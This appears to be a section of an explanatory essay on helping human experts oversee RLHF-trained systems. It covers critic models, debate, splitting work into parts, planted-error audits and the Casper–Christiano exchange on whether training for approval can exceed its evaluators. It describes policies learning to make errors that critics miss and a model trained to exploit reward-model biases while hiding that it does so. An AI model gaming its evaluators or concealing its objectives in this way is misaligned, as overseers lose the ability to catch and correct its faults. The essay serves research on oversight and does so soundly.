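A language model can write a *critique* that points out possible faults in a piece of work. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that model critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

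Experts can save a lot of time by checking only the passages that a critic flags. Suppose 20 of 100 medical answers contain a serious error, and a physician who spends ten minutes on each answer finds 10 of them. A critic flags 16 of the errors and raises 40 false alarms. Checking only the 56 flagged passages, at three minutes each, takes the physician under 3 hours instead of nearly 17 and can catch up to 16 errors. But no physician reads the four errors that the critic missed before they reach patients. If training uses these judgements, the policy will gradually learn to make the kinds of error that the critic misses, as policies did with weak rubric judges.

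In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the expert decides. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debates, compared with 60% without help. A tool checked the debaters' quotations against the story, which gave the judges a kind of evidence that the reward model in Wen's experiment lacked. Debate is less useful when the models share a misconception, or when the decisive evidence is too technical for the judge to follow.

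*Breaking work into parts* lets several experts check pieces that are each short enough to judge well. In another 2024 study by Wen, splitting programming solutions into subtasks helped non-experts repair 33% more of them and work about three times as fast. The risk is that experts miss errors that are visible only when the parts are read together. One physician may approve the dose and another the diagnosis, while nobody notices that the dose is for an adult and the patient is a child. One expert should therefore check how the parts fit together.

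Wen and colleagues complain that researchers have seldom tested these aids on errors that training has made convincing. One detection method based on a model's internal activity was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on theirs. More recent work has begun to build harder tests. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. It replicates a model that four human teams had investigated earlier that year. Because the developers planted the replica's objective, it is a good practice target, but a method that succeeds on it may still miss faults that arise by accident.

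Ordinary tools such as search engines can help too, as they did for the Skywork annotators. A team can test any aid by planting known errors in 30 answers and comparing how many its own experts find with and without the aid. It should also keep some reviews unassisted to catch errors that experts miss when using the aid.

### Can approval train a system that exceeds its evaluators?

All these checks depend on someone being able to recognise good work, given enough time and help. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method or additional safeguards. They count evaluators' haste, bias and incomplete information as tractable, and two other problems as fundamental. The first is that people can't evaluate difficult work well even with full information and plenty of time. The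 second is that training rewards approval, so it rewards misleading evaluators whenever that succeeds. Casper and colleagues think better practice can reduce these two problems but can't remove them.

Christiano defends RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He concedes that evaluating consequences is hard and that a system might behave well only until it can do irreversible harm. But he argues that many remedies share RLHF's basic structure, in which a system learns from expensive evaluations. In debate, for instance, people still judge, but with help from AI. He also thinks it is useful to build the simple version first, so that researchers can observe its failures instead of guessing at them.

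He finds three weak points in the argument that the whole approach is unworkable. Most of the difficulties appear only once systems surpass humans by some unknown margin. It is an open empirical question whether deception would survive simple countermeasures. Critics may also underestimate how much the method can improve.

The experiments above bear on the first of these points. Wen's models were small, and most of the evaluators could presumably have found the right answers with unlimited time. They still accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained, so a system doesn't have to surpass humans in general to get wrong answers accepted by a person who has three minutes. This favours Casper and colleagues. But accuracy rose by 23 points after Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the evidence and fixed the rest of the set-up, which supports Christiano's view that much of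 the problem has ordinary remedies. Neither result covers work that no available expert could check.

To study that case in advance, Christiano suggests training a model with weak evaluators and having stronger ones check the results. A medical team could train on ten-minute judgements by general practitioners with AI assistance, then ask specialists to review the answers with the full records and no time limit. If the specialists' ratings fall while the general practitioners' rise, the assistance isn't good enough, and the team learns this while specialists can still detect the problem. If both rise, the method has worked across that gap in expertise, but relying on it where no specialist can check the answers would still be an extrapolation.
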